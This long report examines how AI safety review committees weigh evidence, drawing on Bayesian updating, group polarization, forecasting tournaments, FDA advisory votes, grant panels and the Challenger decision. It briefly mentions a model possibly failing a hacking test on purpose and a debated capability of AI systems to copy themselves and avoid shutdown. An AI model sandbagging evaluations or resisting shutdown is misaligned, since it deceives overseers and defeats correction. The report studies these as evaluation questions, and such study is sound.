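If the camps do move apart, the reason may be that they disagree about what a result means. Suppose one reviewer puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 40 percent and another puts it at 60. If both give an alarming finding a likelihood ratio of 2, they should move in the same direction, to 57 and 75 percent. But suppose the model fails a test of hacking ability. The first reviewer thinks the failure reflects the model's real ability and gives it a ratio of 1/2. The second suspects that the model failed on purpose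 and gives the failure a ratio of 2. Their estimates move to 25 and 75 percent, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 50.

Each reviewer has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and repeating the test would probably push them further apart. They need evidence on whether the model was sandbagging, because that is what they disagree about.

### Who sits on the committee

Group polarization implies that a committee leaning toward release will usually lean further that way after discussion, and that a worried committee will become more worried. Who is on the committee can therefore matter more than whether a committee or one person judges the risks.

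Voting alone can have this effect. Suppose 80 percent of the staff who built a model favor releasing it, compared with 30 percent of the staff who study its dangers. A company could let one random person from either team decide, or it could use a majority vote of five.

| Who decides | Chance of release with one person | Chance of release with a committee of five |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who built the model | 80% | 94% |
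| Staff who study its dangers | 30% | 16% |

Replacing one person with a committee changes the chance of release by 14 percentage points in either team. Replacing a committee of builders with a committee of safety staff changes that chance by 78 points. Discussion could widen the gap between the two committees, since each would hear mostly arguments it already favored.

The experiments with evenly divided groups suggest that members of a mixed committee would move closer together, especially if each side had arguments the other had not heard. A single skeptic may not be enough, though. Suppose five reviewers put the probability of danger at 5, 5, 10, 10 and 15 percent. If the company replaces the most worried reviewer with someone who says 90 percent, the median is still 10 percent.

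In the lottery experiments, the most cautious member had some influence on the group. Each additional safe choice by that member was associated with about 0.2 additional safe choices by the group, compared with about 0.3 for the median member. But a lone skeptic on a review committee will probably have to persuade colleagues with evidence, because the skeptic's opinion alone will not change their decisions much.

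### When a shift is justified

Whether a committee has polarized or learned something depends mainly on whether its members brought new private evidence to the discussion. An investment experiment by Bougheas and colleagues illustrates this. Members of each group received separate signals about a shared risk, so the researchers knew exactly what evidence each person had.

In one experiment, 84 students judged an investment that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each student drew a card that was right about the investment two times out of three, then discussed it in a group of three. In 27 of the 28 groups, all three members truthfully shared what they had drawn. A student with a good card should have put the chance of a good investment at 67 percent. If the other two had also drawn good cards, everyone should have moved to 89 percent, a more extreme view than any of them held before.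 If all three had instead looked at a single good card, they should have stayed at 67 percent.

After the discussion, the students decided privately how much of £10 to invest.

| Good cards in the group | Probability that the investment was good | Risk-neutral investment | Average actual investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | £0 | £0.89 |
| 1 | 33% | £3 | £2.00 |
| 2 | 67% | £7 | £2.83 |
| 3 | 89% | £10 | £5.07 |

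The groups moved in the direction the evidence supported. When the evidence was good, they invested less than a risk-neutral person would have, but most of the students were cautious from the start. However, while still in their groups, members chose amounts much closer to each other's than to those of people in other groups with the same cards. In 15 groups, all three members chose the same amount, although they did not have to agree. The conversation had affected their choices in ways the cards did not explain, though people can reasonably influence each other's willingness to take risks.

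A review body cannot calculate the right answer so easily, but it can work out how much new evidence its shift would require. Suppose all its members put the probability of danger at 10 percent before a meeting and 4 percent afterward. Their odds have gone from 1 to 9 to 1 to 24. Dividing the new odds by the old gives the likelihood ratio that would justify the change:

1/24 ÷ 1/9 = 3/8

The members have therefore reacted as if they had learned of a finding that is only three eighths as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. The chair can ask what that finding was and who had not known about it before the meeting. If everyone had already read everything that came up, the shift is probably polarization. The main exception is when someone corrects a mistake, for example by showing that two alarming test results came from the same experiment. Such a correction can justify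 a shift without new evidence, but the person who noticed the mistake should be able to demonstrate it to the others.

New evidence does not justify a shift if members share it selectively. Suppose four reviewers each have two private findings, a reassuring one with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and an alarming one with a ratio of 2. The two findings cancel out, so each reviewer's risk estimate stays at 10 percent. All four lean toward release, and each mentions only the reassuring finding. Each reviewer then hears three new reassuring findings, all true, and lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. If they had shared all eight findings, they would have stayed at 10 percent.

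## Forecasting studies in which experts judged AI risk

In the laboratory experiments, researchers usually wrote the problems and knew the answers. Forecasting tournaments are closer to a review body's work, because participants estimate the probabilities of real events from whatever evidence they can find, and their estimates can later be checked against what happened. In 2011, an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament and also used it to test whether people forecast better alone or in teams.

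### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Someone who always says 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

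In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25 people who could share articles and criticize each other's reasoning. In the first year, seeing other people's forecasts made forecasters more accurate, and discussing the reasoning in teams made them more accurate still.

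The researchers dropped the middle arrangement in the second year. They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of their own. The table shows average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
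| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Each team member made a separate forecast, so these are averages of individual scores. They show that the average person forecasts better after talking to a team, but not that a team beats a statistical group of the same size. Team members had also learned how to explain their forecasts and criticize each other constructively, so a committee without that preparation might gain less.

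It is also unclear how much the superforecasters gained from working together. They made more forecasts per question than members of regular teams (an average of 7.8, compared with 1.6), and the experiment had no comparison group of equally able people working alone.

Teams could still do badly when something surprising happened. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. This seemed increasingly unlikely until December, when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained individuals, scoring 1.44 against 1.31, about what they would have scored by forecasting 15 and 19 percent throughout. One question proves little, but a team that is usually right to dismiss unlikely events will score badly when one happens.

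The researchers combined individual forecasts statistically to produce the project's official forecasts. Their best method gave more weight to some forecasters than others, gave less weight to older forecasts, and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Mellers and colleagues credit the project's success to these methods combined with training and teamwork. A company could use this method with its reviewers only if it had scores from many earlier forecasts to set the weights.

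### Four months of argument about extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, applied similar methods to the largest risks facing humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialized in AI and others in nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The tournament had four stages, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next they worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally each team considered another team's arguments.

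The institute rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for accurate forecasts on questions that would soon have an answer. It could not wait for the answers to questions about the distant future, so on those it rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. This gives people a reason to understand the other side, but they can predict others' opinions accurately without knowing whether those opinions are right.

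The median forecasts for 2100 differed widely. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
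| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Limited engagement may be one reason, as one participant later wrote that the tournament took so much effort that they had engaged with others less than they wanted to. Another possible reason is that the arguments about AI risk were already public, so each group may have had little evidence that the other lacked.

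By the summer of 2025, the institute could check the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
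|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the evidence is much weaker because all four probably reflect the same mistake of expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did. The results also concern AI's capabilities rather than whether it will kill anyone.

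The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about long-term risks. An executive therefore could not use these scores to decide whose forecasts about extinction to believe.

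The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. A review body that predicts the next model's capabilities could compare its forecasts with those from such a rule.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive discussion, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Both groups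 looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on ones that would have an answer by 2030.

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the skeptics, but they said a demonstration of these abilities would worry them more. The worried group said that years of progress without such a finding would reassure them. Both groups therefore thought that evidence of dangerous capabilities, which review bodies examine, should affect their views.

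But they expected the question to narrow the 20-percentage-point disagreement by only about 1 point, averaged over its possible answers. Neither group moved substantially toward the other during the project, although participants spent dozens of hours on it and the institute found little sign that they had misunderstood each other's arguments.

Bayes' rule helps explain why so little changed. To move from a probability of 0.12 percent (odds of about 1 to 832) to 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), a skeptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. Three independent findings with a ratio of 6 each would be enough, but a review body will rarely have three independent findings that strong.

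Measuring the gap in percentage points can also be misleading. Suppose both groups accept that a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 4. The skeptics should move from 0.12 to about 0.5 percent and the worried group from 20 to 50 percent. The gap grows from 20 points to almost 50, although everyone has updated correctly. In some cases studied in research on belief polarization, by contrast, people disagree about the evidence itself.

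The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried participants gave this a 40 percent chance and the skeptics gave it 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could cause a disaster and what form it would take. A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs an answer to the shorter-term question, on which the groups disagreed more.

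Scientists who work with their critics on experiments also seldom give up their theories. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some had learned when each side's theory worked, which could help a committee even if its members still disagreed.

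### Judging biological risk before and after the evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute's studies of biological risk come closest to a review body's task, because participants judged how much particular abilities of AI models would add to the danger. One of them, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent.

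The researchers then asked how that risk would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5 for the test result. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030.

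AI had probably matched a top-performing team on the test already. In April 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio announced that leading models outperformed expert virologists on it, and the institute confirmed with SecureBio that OpenAI's o3 could match a top-performing team. TIME magazine, in an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, reported that the forecasters had not known SecureBio was running such tests. The 1.5 percent figure is therefore what experts said they would believe if they saw this result, not a measure of how they reacted when they did.

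The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if the models were also protected against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A review body that considers only a model's abilities could therefore overestimate the danger by a factor of three. But the screening depends on governments and other companies, so an AI company cannot assume that it will happen.

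The institute's 2026 study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* examined how forecasters responded to an actual result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, either with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. The table shows what share of novices the forecasters expected to complete all three main tasks within eight weeks.

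| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, although the samples were too small to show that they were better than the experts. Forecasters overestimated AI here, after underestimating it on the virology test. A model that answers questions better than a virologist may not enable a novice to do a virologist's work, so a review body that treats a written test as a measure of practical danger can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

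Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and gave new estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about two thirds. A modest change was reasonable because the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Its success rates imply that only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial also tested only novices, though other people might misuse a model too, and newer models may help more.

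The forecasters' estimates also became much more similar. They had seen both the trial result and each other's forecasts, so they could have been learning from the trial, from each other, or conforming. Some evidence suggests that surprise at the result wasn't the only cause. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had the least to learn from it, yet their median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent, a slightly larger proportional drop than in the whole group. With so few people, that could be chance.

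The starting figure in this study is harder to explain. These forecasters first gave their estimates after August 2025, months after SecureBio had announced the virology result. If people had reacted to it as the earlier experts said they would, the median should have been near 1.5 percent, but it was 0.3 percent, the same as before. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different and a larger share were superforecasters. The second study also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but that should have raised its estimates. Still, the result gives a company reason to doubt that reviewers will be as alarmed by a finding as they predicted.

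### How forecasts of AI progress have held up

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's new monthly surveys of a panel that began with 339 experts and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In the second round, in August and September 2025, experts estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

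This alone does not make the forecast a bad one, since an event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, but it fits a pattern. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began and that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

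Experience seems to have brought the experts and superforecasters closer together, which argument had not done. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. Most individuals changed their rating by less than a point. However, these ratings measure how important people expect AI to be, and someone can expect AI to transform the world without expecting a catastrophe.

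The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's next survey, which asked directly about AI's dangers. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore partly be disagreeing about how fast it will improve, which they can check much sooner. Superforecasters sometimes gave higher risk estimates than experts. They gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent among experts.

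Even forecasts about the near future can be hard to score. Experts gave a 50 percent chance that the American, British or European authorities would restrict an AI model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

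### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

No one can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, however carefully the question is written. Experts and superforecasters did not converge, which shows that they disagree but not which group is wrong. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both might be wrong.

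When the risk is small, waiting does little to show which estimate is better. Suppose one reviewer puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at a constant 0.3 percent and another at a constant 1.5 percent. A decade without an epidemic is 97 percent likely if the first is right and 86 percent likely if the second is. The likelihood ratio is about 0.89, which should hardly change anyone's mind. It would take about 114 years without an epidemic to favor the lower estimate by 4 to 1. One epidemic would favor the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but only after more than 100,000 people had died.

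*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes that future tournaments reward people for finding early-warning indicators, events that can be checked soon and would change the estimated risk of a later disaster. Such indicators are hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, some of the best ones participants could find would barely narrow their disagreement. An indicator also has to be a real precursor of the disaster, because forecasters could become very good at predicting benchmark scores and learn almost nothing about epidemics.

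*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues against relying on a single probability when the main problem is ignorance. It gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6, and reporting only a figure in between hides how much is unknown. A review body could state how much danger its evidence establishes and how much it cannot rule out, much as OpenAI did in its first announcement about Astra. The executive would still have to decide which end of the range to act on.

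## The record of expert committees in other fields

Committees in other fields also make decisions from mixed evidence, and researchers can sometimes find out within a few years whether those decisions were right. The committees that assess new drugs, research proposals and rocket launches do the work most similar to that of an AI safety review committee. Researchers mostly have to observe these committees rather than run experiments, because no government will send half its drug applications to a committee and half to one person. The record therefore shows more about how committees go wrong than about whether an individual would have done better.

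### Drug approval: voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. When an application is difficult, the agency can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, such as doctors, statisticians and representatives of patients. Members receive written evidence from both the company and the FDA's staff. They usually spend a day hearing presentations, asking questions and discussing the application. They then vote on questions the FDA has set, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the agency does not have to follow their votes.

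Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one after another, and each explained their vote before the next person spoke. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the first voter at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007, the FDA switched to simultaneous voting to stop later voters from following earlier ones, as they do in an information cascade. Members press buttons at the same time and explain their votes after the count.

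Newham and Midjord analyzed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of questions in the earlier years, when members voted in turn, and on 29 percent later, when they voted simultaneously. Herding would produce this difference, but so would drugs that were easier to judge in the earlier years. The researchers therefore built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own assessment and others also learn from the votes they have heard. They estimated how common each type was from the order of the votes when members voted in turn and from the votes cast simultaneously.

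About half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. With an average of about 13 votes per question, that is little more than one changed vote each time. Herding still made the committees look much more united. In simulations where a favorable answer was right half the time, it raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 percent.

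Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 percent compared with 38). In the simulations, committees reached the right answer more often when members all voted at the same time, especially when their information was poor. These results depend on the model's assumptions about why members vote alike, and Newham and Midjord did not check them against what later happened to the drugs.

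*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes from 1997 to 2005 on a panel that reviews heart and circulatory devices. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or at once. If members were simply herding, later speakers should have been less likely to be in the minority. However, the analysis left out unanimous votes, in which herding would have been most complete.

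### Did the new rule improve the discussion?

Members who must vote without hearing anyone else's vote have more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues think. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou tested this idea in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, using transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. They measured how widely the words in each discussion ranged in meaning. After the voting rule changed, discussions became broader, and members shared speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to each other. The broader discussion statistically accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining direct effect of the voting rule was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

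A wide range of words is only a rough sign that members are sharing private evidence, since they may just be straying off topic. Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA can require on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
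|---|---|---|
| Company or FDA withdrew the drug over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| FDA added a boxed warning to a drug that had none | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| FDA strengthened an existing boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

Committees did not achieve this by turning down more drugs. They recommended 67 percent of new drugs before the change and 72 percent after it. But the later drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to appear. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically clear.

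Every committee changed its rule on the same day, so there was no control group. Other changes around 2007, including the FDA's tighter limits on conflicts of interest, could explain part of the improvement. The researchers controlled for members' conflicts and got similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. They could not count good drugs that committees rejected, because those drugs rarely reached the market.

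### When the FDA overrules its advisers

The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA* (Wonder, 2023) summarizes a study of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, in which 88 percent of the agency's actions matched the committee's vote. In Chan and Markou's data, the FDA followed 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of majority ones. If the agency treats unanimity as a sign of strong evidence, one or two members who vote with the others just to follow them can make a weak case look much stronger.

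The FDA's agreement with its advisory committees does not prove that they influenced it, because the agency's staff and the committees see much of the same evidence and might have reached the same answer separately. The agency departs from its advisers more often when they discuss products already on sale. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a study of 27 meetings about safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals. The FDA's action differed from the committee's recommendation in 13 cases, and in 12 of those the agency was less restrictive. Advisers may find it harder to get restrictions on a product people already use, and the same could apply to an AI model that a company has already released.

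The FDA can also avoid disagreeing with its advisory committees by not consulting them. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to get away from panels that vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Fattorini (2025) notes in *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* that Tidmarsh later retreated from this position, and such votes have continued. Al-Faruque (2026) describes two from July 2026 in *This Week at FDA*, when a committee voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy and 10 to 3 for a melanoma treatment. The FDA began a nationwide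 search for new committee members in September 2026 (FDA, 2026).

Another vote that July showed how much a committee's decision can depend on its members. The FDA had convened a panel on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Some of the panelists promoted the products, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. The vote on two of the peptides was 8 to 6, with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*), so replacing two supporters with opponents would have reversed the result. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the panel narrowly backed four peptides in all, despite little evidence that they worked or were safe.

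Financial ties do not always push votes toward approval, however. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that FDA advisers with ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval if conflicts were defined narrowly, as the agency defines them, but less likely if they were defined more broadly. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than financial ties did.

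That finding concerns outsiders who have some connection to the industry. When an AI company reviews its own model, the reviewers are largely its employees. The FDA treats employment as a much more serious problem, and in 2025 it restricted employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its committees, with rare exceptions.

FDA committees also meet in public and usually include people who do not work together. Chan and Markou suggest that dissent may be riskier inside an organization, where members have bosses and long-term colleagues, so a rule that encourages people to draw out each other's views could help more there. They did not test this. Some of the FDA evidence favors standing committees, since regular members herded less than temporary ones and discussions ranged more widely when members had met before. An AI company's committee could benefit from its members' familiarity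 with each other but be hampered by hierarchy, and the FDA's record can't show which would matter more.

### Grant panels that scored the same applications

The FDA sends each application to one committee, so nobody learns whether another committee would have disagreed. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement by creating four grant review panels. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. The panels followed the NIH's procedure and reviewed proposals from the same set of 25 on cancer research.

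Three reviewers on each panel read a proposal in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). As at the NIH, each panel discussed only the half of its proposals with the best initial scores. After the discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored the proposal too. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when scores agree perfectly, about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative when they agree less.

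| | Before discussion, all proposals | Before discussion, only those later discussed | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree much more, but it did not bring the panels closer to each other. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, which Pier and colleagues emphasize, but most of that fall comes from dropping the proposals that panels had already screened out. On the proposals they discussed, the panels agreed no more than chance before or after discussion. A separate comparison suggests that discussion moved the panels' scores further apart. For the 12 proposals that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel's score grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, although a gap that large could arise by chance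 about one time in 20.

For example, two panels reviewed the same proposal, and both started with an average score of 3. On the first panel, all three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. The second panel's average was still 3 at the end. Pier and colleagues found 15 challenges like the chair's across the four meetings. Reviewers changed their scores more often on panels with more challenges, but four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes.

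Each panel seems to have worked out its own idea of what a score meant. This makes members consistent with each other, but they still don't know whether their standard is right. Suppose a proposal deserves a 4 and three reviewers give it 2, 4 and 6. Their average is right even though they disagree widely. If the first reviewer persuades the other two to give it a 2, all three agree, but their average is two points too low.

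Nobody knows what scores the 25 proposals deserved, so the experiment cannot show which panel was most accurate. Later results give only a partial answer. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* finds that the NIH's scores are weak predictors of how much a project will produce, but researchers cannot see what rejected projects would have achieved.

The experiment also made agreement harder than it might be elsewhere. All 25 projects eventually won NIH funding, nine only after the applicants revised and resubmitted them, so few can have been very weak. The reviewers also knew that no money depended on their scores. But a larger Finnish study that Pier and colleagues cite had a similar result. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals, and discussion did not make the reviews more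 reliable.

Reviewers of AI models have to interpret phrases at least as vague as "excellent", such as OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A company normally convenes only one committee, so it can see how well the members agree with each other but not whether a different committee would have reached the same verdict. Members who review many models together may agree more over time, but the evidence from grant panels gives executives little reason to take this as a sign that their judgments are becoming more accurate.

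### The evening before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, 34 engineers and managers at three sites held a teleconference about whether it was too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets. Its engineers feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Managers at NASA challenged the evidence. Thiokol asked for a break, and its managers then withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger took off at about 31°F. Gas burned through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

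The O-rings in these joints had suffered damage on seven of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA could examine. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticized managers for comparing only the flights with damage. Among those seven, damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Including the 16 flights without damage reveals a relationship between temperature and damage.

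| Temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

The middle column alone shows damage on four cold flights and three warm ones. The full table shows that these were all of the cold flights but only 16 percent of the warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250.

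Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 flights to estimate the danger at 31°F. They fitted a curve for the chance of damage to each of the six main O-rings in these joints:

log-odds of damage = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

This gives each ring about a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F and an 82 percent chance at 31°F, so about five of the six should have suffered damage at 31°F. Each joint had a backup ring, so damage to one ring did not necessarily mean disaster, and the three statisticians also estimated the chance that gas would get past both rings. They put the probability of a catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13 percent or more, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

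The launch was 22 degrees colder than any earlier one, so these estimates are uncertain and depend on the shape of the curve. The statisticians also knew from the accident which variable to study. The simple table does not require a curve, but someone had to think of making it and have the temperatures at hand. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), co-written by Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, argues that the engineers did not have all of this data that night.

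### Pressure or ordinary engineering rules

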